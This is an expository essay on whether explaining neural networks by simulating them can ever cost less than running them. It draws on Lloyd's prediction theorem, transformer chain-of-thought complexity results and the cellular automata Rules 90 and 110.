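# Computational complexity limits on explaining neural networks by simulating their computation

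## Running, predicting and explaining a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. An optimiser, not a person, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of data. Someone can therefore read every number in a network without knowing why it labels one photograph a cat and the next a dog. One way to find out is to simulate the network, which means following its internal calculation from input to output.

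Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how many steps a task requires, raises a difficulty for explaining a neural network by simulating its computation. Following every step of a calculation takes at least as much work as performing it, so it is unclear what such an explanation offers beyond running the network. The number of steps needed to run a network is easy to work out, but it is a poor guide to the work needed to explain one, because people who ask for an explanation seldom want just a single output.

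### The cost of one forward pass

The simplest networks to analyse are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a definition that suits the purpose. The input x is a list of n numbers. The first layer multiplies it by an n-by-n table of numbers, the matrix W⁽¹⁾, and so produces n weighted sums of the inputs. A simple function φ then acts on each sum separately. Their usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer takes the results as its own input. With L hidden layers, the whole network is

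$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi_L\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi_1(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big)$$

The weights are the entries of the matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers that φ produces during the computation, and they depend on the input. A forward pass is one evaluation of the formula. Executing a feedforward network, which means running it on an input to get its output, consists of a single forward pass.

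The widest networks that Wu and colleagues test have four hidden layers of width 256, and so five 256-by-256 matrices with 327,680 weights in total. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass needs about 655,000 operations. The ReLU steps add only 1,024 comparisons. The same rule of two operations per weight holds for much larger systems. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth data, derives it for a single dense layer, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies it to each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model processes. Language models also need further operations to compare tokens with one another.

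A processor that performs a trillion operations a second finishes the 655,000 operations in under a microsecond, while a person doing one a second, without sleeping or making mistakes, would need just over seven and a half days.

Step-by-step simulation, which reproduces every intermediate state of a computation to learn its result, is thus trivial for a machine and infeasible for a person. On a machine, it is a second forward pass, which produces the same output as running the network normally, along with 1,024 activations that still need explaining.

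### What people ask for

When the request is for one output on one input, a forward pass is enough, and for a network of this size there is little reason to look for a method that needs less computation. A shortcut, meaning a method that gets the same answer with much less work than step-by-step simulation, becomes useful when the network is enormous or there are very many inputs.

A claim about all inputs is harder to check than a claim about one. If each of the 256 inputs can only be on or off, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, roughly a 1 with 77 zeros after it, and no computer will ever run them all. Someone who wants to be certain that the network never produces a particular output therefore has to reason from the weights. Averages are easier, because they can be estimated by sampling (running the network on randomly drawn inputs). Wu and colleagues estimate that an error of about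 ε takes about 1/ε² forward passes, so an error of 0.01 takes some ten thousand, still well under a second of work. Sampling works poorly for rare events. An output that occurs on one input in a trillion would turn up about once in a trillion passes, which would take seven and a half days at the speed above.

Explaining a network's behaviour can mean identifying which part of the network is responsible for it. A forward pass exposes every activation but does not show which ones mattered. Researchers often propose a circuit, a part of the network that they claim is enough to produce the behaviour. They have to find this circuit, and a network with 1,024 hidden units has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets of units to choose from. They also have to test the claim, for instance by disabling everything else on a range of inputs and checking that the behaviour persists. Such an explanation is faithful if it agrees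 with what the network computes, to a stated degree and on stated inputs.

Simulating a network takes at least as much computation as running it, but this limit matters mainly for predicting single outputs. A proof that covers all 2²⁵⁶ inputs could take a billion times as much computation as one forward pass and still take far less than running the network on every input.

### Finding, storing and using an explanation

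The work of finding an explanation, the space it takes up, and the work of using it each time should be measured separately. A lookup table that lists the right output for every input takes about as little work to use as any explanation could. But for the on-or-off network it would have 2²⁵⁶ rows, and filling them in would take as many forward passes. The weights, at the other extreme, take no work to find for someone who already has the file and take up 327,680 numbers, but each use requires the full 655,000 operations.

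A puzzle that the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest set in 1999 shows how much these computational requirements can differ. The task is to compute the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n, a 2048-bit product of two prime numbers (The Register, 2019). The obvious method starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after each squaring. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, t is roughly 80 trillion, and the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot spent three and a half years on the solution. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, puts the computation at three years and three months.

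Rivest himself could compute the answer quickly because he had chosen the two primes, p and q. Anyone who knows them can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p−1)(q−1), which takes about fifty squarings, and then finish with about two thousand more. This shortcut fits into roughly 2,048 bits and takes a moment to use. A solver who knows only n would have to factor it to find the shortcut, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a well-chosen number of this size.

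A second team finished the puzzle in two months, using specialised hardware that did each squaring faster. They still performed the same 80 trillion squarings, because faster hardware doesn't reduce the number of steps.

### Short descriptions and long runs

Even a system with a very short description can be hard to predict. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program or text that specifies an object, so it measures space rather than the time needed for prediction.

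The clearest examples come from Turing machines, idealised computers that move along a tape of symbols and follow a small table of rules. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten entries in its table. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) counts 16,679,880,978,201 such machines, so 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The paper proves that, among those that stop when started on a blank tape, the slowest runs for 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer handles easily. The slowest six-state machine currently known to stop runs for more steps than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

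Nobody has simulated that machine until it stops, and nobody ever will. Researchers know that it stops and have a lower bound on the number of steps it takes, so they must have reasoned about its rules without stepping through them. A long run therefore rules out step-by-step simulation but not other kinds of argument.

Networks can also have short descriptions that don't make their outputs faster to predict. Wu and colleagues draw their weights at random. If a computer's random number generator supplies them, a few lines of code and one starting number will regenerate all 327,680 exactly. But predicting an output from this description takes more work than using the weights directly, because the user has to regenerate them before running the same forward pass. A compressed explanation can be shorter than the weights, or it can take less computation than running the network on the inputs in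 question, and showing one of these does not establish the other.

### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theorists study how the amount of computation a problem requires grows with its size, and they write this growth in big-O notation. A task takes O(n²) steps if, once n is large enough, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n². With a fixed number of layers, a forward pass through a network of width n takes O(n²) operations, so doubling the width from 256 to 512 roughly quadruples their number. The notation omits the fixed multiple, which can matter a lot for a network of one particular size.

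A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than Nᵏ, where N is the size of the input and k is a fixed whole number. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility, although Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity* that the definition allows k to be large. Exponential growth is considered infeasible. The 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs above are an example, since each additional on-or-off value would double their number.

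NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, even if that evidence is hard to find. Mole compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take days to assemble but only a glance to check. One problem in NP is whether any on-or-off input pushes a network's output above some threshold, since a single forward pass can confirm that a given input does so. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven.

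These labels normally describe the worst case, meaning the resources needed on the hardest instance. The average case is the mean over a stated distribution of instances. Theorists have good reason to prefer the worst case, because any problem becomes easy on selected instances if someone stores the answers in advance. But we may learn little from worst-case results about typical instances. Mole gives the example of the video game Tetris, where certain questions about how many lines a sequence of blocks can complete are NP-hard. The proof translates logic problems into sequences of blocks, so we learn very little from it about the random sequences that players meet.

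An arbitrary network can have any weights, including ones set by hand to make analysis difficult, whereas an optimiser sets a trained network's weights by fitting data. Worst-case theorems, including the physicist Seth Lloyd's about predicting an arbitrary decision-maker, prove that hard instances exist but leave open whether training ever produces them. They don't show that trained networks are easy to analyse, either. An average-case theorem could settle the question, but it would need a precise distribution of trained networks, which the training process does not provide. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by studying untrained networks, whose weights follow a bell curve of known width.

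### Simulation as a standard for interpretability

In the literature on interpretable machine learning, simulation first meant a person working through a model's computation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) used "simulatability" for the strictest sense of model transparency, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. A model that requires a week of unbroken arithmetic for one output is not simulatable under any reading of "reasonable".

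Lipton also noticed that a large model may need little computation to make a prediction. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. A full tree that is twenty questions deep has over two million nodes, but any single prediction uses only twenty of the questions. Lipton concluded that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. He also concluded that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

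Current language models show the same split. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) notes that one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 sub-networks ("experts") in each layer and uses eight for each token. Following one token therefore means following eight experts per layer, but an account of everything the model might do has to cover all 128.

Later authors used the term "simulatability" more loosely. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a usage in which it means the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation, without having to step through the model's computation. Researchers now score explanations on that basis.

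Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the older, stricter version in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work through small models by hand, following written instructions for every sum, and kept the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. The neural networks had three units in the hidden layer and at most five inputs. On a yes-or-no question that guessing would get right half the time, 717 people got the decision tree right, 592 a logistic regression (a single weighted sum) and 556 the neural network. Some took more than half an hour over a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. They concede that no other type of model in the study was that large, so the difficulty may come from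 networks themselves rather than the number of operations. Even so, 655,000 operations is thousands of times more than the limit they suggest.

Slack and colleagues then changed the input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could still see their earlier working but had no blanks for a fresh calculation. For the neural networks, 499 of the 930 answered correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Arithmetic errors in the first round explain only part of this. Of the 556 people who had simulated the network correctly, 337 (61 per cent) also got the follow-up right, compared with 83 per cent for the decision trees. Many people who had correctly carried out the network's entire computation by hand therefore still could not say what it would do with a slightly different input.

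## Predicting an arbitrary decision-maker

Volunteers may have failed to predict a small network that they had just worked through by hand because human patience and memory are limited. Computers do not share those limits, but Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argued that no general method can predict a system with less work than running it. He wanted to explain why people feel that their choices are open until they make them, even if physics fixes every choice in advance. But his proof covers anything that a computer can simulate, so it seems to cover neural networks too.

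### Deciders and the halting problem

Lloyd defines a decider as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and makes a decision, such as a person, dog, phone or thermostat. He considers only yes-or-no decisions and assumes that a Turing machine can simulate the laws of physics, so every decider corresponds to some program. Because programs are finite texts, they can all be numbered. Given problem number k, decider number d either outputs d(k), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or runs forever without answering.

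A universal predictor is a single procedure that can predict every program of a given kind. For deciders, it would have to compute f(d, k), the answer that decider d gives to problem k, or F (for "fail") if d never answers. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. A program that computed f would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Lloyd adds that there is no way to work out in advance which decisions are predictable.

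As Lloyd acknowledges, this may not matter much for real decisions. The proof requires deciders that can run for any length of time, but a dog facing a rival has to fight or flee within seconds. With a deadline, f becomes computable, because a predictor can run the decider until time is up and treat a missing answer as a no. The remaining question is how long the prediction takes.

### The proof with a deadline

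The deadline for decider d to answer problem k is T(|d| + |k|) steps, where |d| and |k| are the lengths in bits of the decider's description and the problem, and T grows with their sum. A late answer counts as 0, so every value of f(d, k) is now either 0 or 1. These values form an infinite table, with a row for each decider and a column for each problem.

Lloyd borrows the next step, diagonalisation, from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Suppose that some predictor can compute every entry in the table within the deadline. Anyone who has it can build a new decider, g, which finds out how decider k would answer problem k and then gives the opposite answer:

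$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k)$$

The letter k appears twice because the same number can refer to a decider and to a problem.

A corner of the table shows what g does. Suppose decider 1 answers yes to odd numbers, decider 2 to numbers above 2, and decider 3 to every number.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Decider 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Decider 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
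| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is 1, 0, 1, so g answers 0, 1, 0. It differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2 and from decider 3 on problem 3, so it cannot be any of them. If the table has only three deciders, g can be a fourth without contradiction. But the full table has a row for every decider, including g. If g is number 4, its answer to problem 4 must be the opposite of f(4, 4), and f(4, 4) is by definition that same answer. That is impossible, so the fast predictor cannot exist.

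The contradiction holds only if g meets its own deadline, a point Lloyd passes over quickly. Before g can use the predictor, it has to make a second copy of k, which takes a number of steps proportional to k's length. Afterwards it has to flip the answer. If the predictor uses all of its allotted time, g finishes slightly late, so its entry in the table is 0 and it can output a late 1 without contradicting anything. Lloyd's sketch therefore rules out only predictors that leave enough time for the copying and the flip.

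One can close this gap if T grows faster than linearly with input length. By a standard theorem, every Turing machine has an equivalent that takes about half as many steps, plus the time needed to read the input. On long inputs, halving g's running time saves more time than the copying takes. One can also make g's description as long as the argument requires by adding states that g never uses.

Lloyd concludes that a general method for predicting what a decider d will decide "must sometimes take longer than it takes d actually to make the decision". He then extends the argument to deciders that can answer questions about other deciders and about themselves, and infers that simulating oneself takes more work than being oneself.

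### How much longer prediction takes

The proof gives only a lower bound on prediction time, so the true figure could be just above T or far above it. Lloyd cites Hartmanis and Stearns for an upper bound of O(T²) steps to compute g. With a deadline of a million steps, that would be around a trillion. In 1966, F. C. Hennie and Stearns reduced the time for universal simulation to O(T log T). The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so prediction would take about 20 million steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the simulated machine but not on how long it runs.

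The logarithmic factor comes from the extra work of simulating several tapes on one. A Turing machine can have any number of tapes, each with its own reading position, but a universal machine, which can run any other machine from a description, has a fixed number. It may therefore have to store several simulated tapes on one of its own and keep moving between their reading positions. On a model closer to an ordinary computer, in which a program can reach any memory cell in one step, universal simulation takes only a fixed multiple of the original running time, with no logarithmic factor.

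So the hardest predictions take more than T steps, but step-by-step simulation can make them in not much more than T. This still rules out large shortcuts, such as a universal predictor that always finishes in the square root of T steps.

Complexity theorists know this argument mainly as a proof of the time hierarchy theorem. Computing g takes longer than T, but not much longer, so a slightly larger time limit lets a machine solve a problem it otherwise couldn't. Under this theorem, for any two reasonable time limits t₁ and t₂, if t₂ grows faster than t₁ log t₁, Turing machines can solve some problems in t₂ steps that they can't solve in t₁.

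### From "sometimes" to "on average"

Lloyd's theorem guarantees that any predictor that must handle every decider will exceed its time limit in at least one case. It does not imply that a given decider is slow to predict. Some deciders are, such as the machine that computes g in about T log T steps, because no program gives all the same answers within T steps. But Hartmanis and Stearns designed that machine for a proof, so we can infer little from it about deciders with other origins.

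Lloyd writes, both in the proof and in his summary of it, that prediction must "sometimes" take longer than the decision. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much computational effort as we do "on average". The proof doesn't support the average claim, because an average requires a distribution over deciders and problems, and Lloyd specifies none. For each predictor, his construction produces a decider that the predictor fails on, but it doesn't show how common such deciders are.

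The same mistake appears in later work. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, credit Lloyd with showing that prediction "typically" takes more time than the decision. In an earlier version of their paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) recognized that much can depend on the order of the quantifiers, and they quoted a remark in which Lloyd states the result correctly. Adapting a saying attributed to Abraham Lincoln, he wrote that some deciders are always predictable and every decider is sometimes predictable, but it is impossible to predict every decider all the time.

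Some of Lloyd's own examples of deciders are very predictable. A thermostat has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can predict it with a single comparison, which is as much work as the thermostat does. Lloyd denies that a thermostat would regard itself as having free will, partly because it is too simple to simulate itself. The table still includes a row for it, as it does for every other trivial program.

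His other example is his own lunches at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife went for years. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order. She didn't need to simulate his deliberations, because she had in effect a lookup table with one entry, compiled from earlier lunches. The table worked because his deliberations didn't change what he ordered.

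Such a table exists for any decider and any finite list of problems. As with networks, someone has to fill it in first, so it saves work only if the same questions come up again, and it fails on questions outside the list. Lloyd's wife would have been wrong on any day he ordered something else, but the theorem is about predictors that never make a mistake. Lloyd reports a related result for the halting problem that allows for error. Every method must fail some fraction of the time, but better methods can bring that fraction lower and lower.

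Every decider also has a faster equivalent. If a Turing machine treats a block of tape cells as one symbol, it can do several of the original steps at once. With large enough blocks, it can finish in half or a tenth as many steps, though its table of rules becomes much larger. Faster hardware can also reduce the time taken, without reducing the number of steps. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and announces the person's decision before the person has reached it. These speedups are consistent with the theorem, but they conflict with his remark that one can't shortcut the decision-making process.

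Even where prediction is hard, the connection with free will is open to dispute. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, agree that a decider does not consciously know its decision until it has made it. But they think it feels free because it recognizes that it has options and that choosing between them takes further computation. On that account, Lloyd could feel free in front of the menu even if his wife knew what he would order.

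### Does a predictor have to copy the decider?

Lloyd's wife predicted his decision correctly without reproducing his reasoning. Krumm and Müller ask whether such predictions are exceptions and most successful ones have to reproduce the system's internal process.

Their example is John, a cook who chooses from thousands of possible breakfasts every morning. Some days he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose researchers scan his home overnight, including his brain, and simulate it on a computer locked in a safe. The computer may finish before breakfast or long after. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John was the source of his decision depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his memories and emotions to arrive at the omelette, not on when the computer finishes.

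Krumm and Müller say a process has computational sourcehood if its outputs can typically be reproduced only by running an almost exact step-by-step simulation that includes every functionally relevant part of the process, however long that takes. Stephen Wolfram's related idea of computational irreducibility is more concerned with whether a prediction can be faster than the process. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of Turing machines has computational sourcehood, whichever universal machine is used to predict them.

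The universal machine in a textbook by Hennie behaves as Krumm and Müller expect. It stores the simulated machine's state and tape in marked regions of its own tape and updates them after each simulated step, so an observer could easily read off the whole history. But the conjecture can't be true of every simulated machine. Krumm and Müller describe one that takes an n-bit input, computes the 2ⁿ-th prime number, and stops without printing anything. A universal machine with one additional check could recognise this program and stop immediately. The conjecture therefore has to exclude machines with obvious inefficiencies, which Krumm and Müller describe only intuitively.

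Defining what it means for one computation to contain another is also hard. Krumm and Müller show that one natural definition, which requires a simple function that reads the original's states from the simulation's states, is too permissive. Their example is a machine that ignores its input and only counts its own steps. The function can read the count, run the original for that many steps, and output the result. Under this definition, the counting machine simulates every Turing machine, even if the function must run in time proportional to the length of what it reads.

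The definition can also be too strict. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that carries out every step of the original but keeps nearly all of the simulated tape encrypted, using a key that takes exponential time to compute. No function that could reasonably be called simple could read that tape. In their last version of the conjecture, they replace simplicity with a requirement that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the simulation. They don't rigorously define "similar" or prove the conjecture.

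The clock example shows a risk in explaining a neural network by training a second model to decode its activations. If the decoder is powerful enough to compute the answer by itself, its success is poor evidence that the network had already computed it.

### Networks of a fixed size

Neither version of Lloyd's argument applies to feedforward networks of a fixed size. The halting problem does not arise, because a forward pass ends after the same number of layers for every input. A universal predictor that meets the deadline is also easy to write. For the networks with five 256-by-256 matrices, it is a short program that reads any set of weights and any input and performs the usual 655,000 operations. Simulating any network with that architecture therefore takes about as much computation as running it.

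The diagonal construction fails here because a network's input layer is too small to hold the network's own description. Repeating Lloyd's proof would require a network g, with the same architecture as the rest, that takes in a network's description, predicts its output and reverses it. The description consists of 327,680 weights, but the input layer accepts only 256 numbers. A network that accepted the weights together with an input would need 327,936 input units, and if all its layers were that wide, each matrix would have more than 100 billion entries. Such a network might predict the smaller ones, but it would not be one of them, so the proof would not require it to predict itself.

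Some networks have weights regular enough to compress into a description of 256 numbers. Even for these networks, g would have to both unpack the description and reproduce a computation with four hidden layers, using only four hidden layers of its own.

Lloyd's theorem therefore sets no minimum on the work needed to predict or explain a network of fixed size. That work depends on the weights. If the last matrix contains only zeros, the network outputs zero on every input, and one sentence explains it completely. Carefully chosen weights might produce a network that can't be predicted or explained with less work than running it.

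### Models that generate text without limit

The argument becomes relevant again when a network of fixed size can compute for any length of time. A recurrent network does this by feeding its own state back in as input. If that state can hold an unlimited amount of information, for instance in numbers of unlimited precision, the network can simulate a Turing machine.

Language models get a similar ability from the text they write. Most are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens. A transformer produces one token per forward pass, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to produce the next token. A "chain of thought" is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer.

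A transformer that answers immediately is much like a feedforward network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers to circuits of logic gates, because both process information in a fixed number of parallel stages. Under standard assumptions, a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits for these problems have a fixed depth regardless of input length, a number of gates that grows polynomially with that length, and some gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

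*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how far intermediate steps lift this restriction depends on their number. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer remains close to TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once. With polynomially many steps, according to the review of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine.

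*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives one such simulation. The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it has just written and the movements of its heads, so the generated text is a complete log of the computation.

It follows that a method for predicting the final answer of every such transformer would also predict every Turing machine, so Lloyd's lower bound carries over. For transformers that write r tokens, a universal predictor must sometimes take more than roughly r steps. But running the transformer takes longer than that, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones and the total work grows as r². Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, give the known relations, which they take from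 Merrill and Sabharwal. Leaving out logarithmic factors, these are

$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(r^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(r) is the set of yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve in O(r) steps, CoT(r) is the set that transformers can solve with O(r) intermediate tokens, and n is the length of the input. Since r² is much larger than r, these relations leave room for a universal predictor considerably faster than running the transformer, but they don't suggest how to build one.

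Le and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem. For any reasonable r that is at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers can solve problems with r^(1+ε) steps that they cannot solve with r steps. They could not readily use diagonalisation, because it is unclear what it would mean for a transformer to read another transformer's description and simulate it, so they used Turing machines as an intermediary. From the known simulations and the original hierarchy theorem, they could quickly show a weaker result, that r⁹ steps achieve more than r.

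To narrow the gap, they added filler symbols to the input, which makes the number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. They used this to prove that if r^(1+ε) steps achieved no more than r steps, then r^(1+2ε) steps wouldn't either. Repeating the argument would eventually extend this to r⁹ steps, which contradicts the earlier result.

A model can do some of the computation without writing it out as text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that send their internal state through the same layers L times for each token. They need about L times fewer tokens to simulate a Turing machine, so a reader has less text to follow, but the total number of passes through the layers, and therefore the amount of computation, stays roughly the same.

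Even when a transformer is simulating a Turing machine, running the transformer may be a wasteful way to predict it. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives a construction in which the transformer stays the same size however long the input is. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) points out that this construction needs at least on the order of s tokens to simulate one step of a machine that uses s cells of memory. Someone who knew which machine the transformer was simulating could run that machine directly and save at least a factor of s. Lloyd's theorem doesn't forbid an explanation that provides this shortcut, because the shortcut doesn't have to work for other transformers.

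Actual language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of this limit, called the context window. A model with a fixed window has finitely many possible contexts, so if it always chooses the most likely next token, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself. In principle, all its future behaviour is therefore predictable. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,280,000 full-length contexts, too many for anyone to use this fact to make a prediction.

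All of these simulations use weights chosen for the purpose. Merrill and Sabharwal note that limits on what transformers can compute are also limits on what they can learn, since training cannot find weights that do not exist. But training may never find weights that simulate a Turing machine, even if they exist.

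## Cellular automata with and without shortcuts

Lloyd's theorem applies to predictors that have to handle every decider, so it leaves open whether any particular system is slow to predict. Cellular automata are easier to study individually, because each has a single fixed rule that fits on one line. For the automaton Rule 90, about twenty comparisons are enough to predict a cell at the millionth step. Rule 110 is just as short, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it.

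An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that all update together at each step. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
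|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pattern that starts from a single black cell can spread by one cell on each side per step, so row t has up to 2t + 1 cells. Simulating t steps therefore takes about t² cell updates.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying cellular automata in the early 1980s. He sorted them into four classes by their long-term behaviour. Class 1 settles into a steady state, class 2 produces periodic or nested patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 produces local structures that move and interact. Based on numerical experiments, he proposed that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the state after t steps with less work than carrying out all t steps.

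Computational irreducibility began as an observation that some patterns seemed to have no shortcut. Krumm and Müller note that Wolfram's 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, gives examples of it but no exact definition.

### The shortcut for Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Adding the two neighbours and keeping only the remainder after division by 2 gives the same result. Pascal's triangle also builds each number by adding the two above it, so from a single black cell Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even ones in white. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the start has the value

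$$\binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

if t + x is even, and is white otherwise.

A theorem by Édouard Lucas makes this quick to evaluate. The binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. For t = 6, which is 110 in binary, this holds for k = 000, 010, 100 and 110, or 0, 2, 4 and 6 in decimal. The corresponding row of Pascal's triangle is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, and its odd entries are at those positions, counting from 0.

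Finding the colour of one cell at step 1,000,000 takes about 20 comparisons, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits. Simulating the whole pattern up to that step takes about a trillion updates. At step one trillion, the shortcut takes 40 comparisons and the simulation about 10²⁴ updates.

The shortcut also works for other starting rows. Each black cell in the starting row produces its own copy of the triangle, and where copies overlap, a cell is black if an odd number of the copies are black there. Seven of the 20 binary digits of 1,000,000 are 1s, so any cell at step 1,000,000 depends on exactly 2⁷ = 128 cells of the starting row. Predicting its color only requires checking whether an odd number of those 128 are black.

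Other patterns have shortcuts that are easier to spot. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point to Rule 158, whose rows repeat one short block of cells on odd steps and another on even steps. They found no such regularity for Rules 30 and 110.

### Defining irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that would settle such cases. One candidate required only that no program compute row n faster than the automaton does. They thought this left out part of Wolfram's idea, that a predictor must also go through the same stages as the automaton. But requiring exactly the same stages would be too strict. A program that kept a slightly altered copy of every row and corrected only the last one would not meet that requirement, yet nobody would call it a shortcut.

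In Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition, a program approximates a simulation if, on its way to row n, it writes down data for each earlier row in order, and a second, fixed program can quickly turn those data into the real rows. The time this second program takes must become negligible compared with the average time the best simulation spends on a row. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n, for all n, approximates a simulation. They prove that no program can compute row n of an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the best simulation.

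The words "for all n" are essential. As they point out, the fastest program for any single row is one that just prints it.

However, the definition's time limit excludes some programs that do run the simulation. If simulating n rows takes about n² steps, the average per row is about n, so the second program gets far fewer than n steps to reconstruct a row of up to 2n + 1 cells, which is too few to change them all. Suppose a program runs the whole simulation with black and white swapped, and swaps them back at the end. Under a literal reading of the definition, this program doesn't approximate a simulation, so its existence would make the automaton reducible. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) loosens the limit to a time proportional to the average. The swapped program then counts as approximating a simulation, but the 2011 proof depends on the tighter limit.

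Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions satisfy the definition, because its details can be chosen in so many ways. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates but do not prove that any of them qualifies. According to *Explaining Emergence*, there was still no rigorous proof for Rule 110 twelve years later.

### What is known about Rule 110

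Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Matthew Cook published the proof in 2004. Small patterns travel across the automaton's regular background, and when they collide they pass through, destroy or change one another. Cook arranged streams of these patterns to act as the data and instructions of a simple computer that repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and sometimes adds new symbols at the end. His starting rows contain elaborate patterns that repeat forever on both sides, so the proof doesn't cover the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

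Because Rule 110 is universal, no general method can answer some questions about its unlimited future, just as none can solve the halting problem. Universality alone doesn't determine how much work it takes to predict step t. Universal Turing machines allow no large shortcuts because they simulate other machines with very little slowdown. Cook's construction for Rule 110, however, was exponentially slower than the machines it simulated, which left open the possibility of enormous shortcuts.

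In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed most of the remaining room for a shortcut in predicting Rule 110. They found a way for the automaton to simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, and used it to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to determine, from a starting row, the colour of a given cell after t steps, where t is at most the length of the input. Simulation solves this in about t² updates, so the problem belongs to P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It is P-complete because every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

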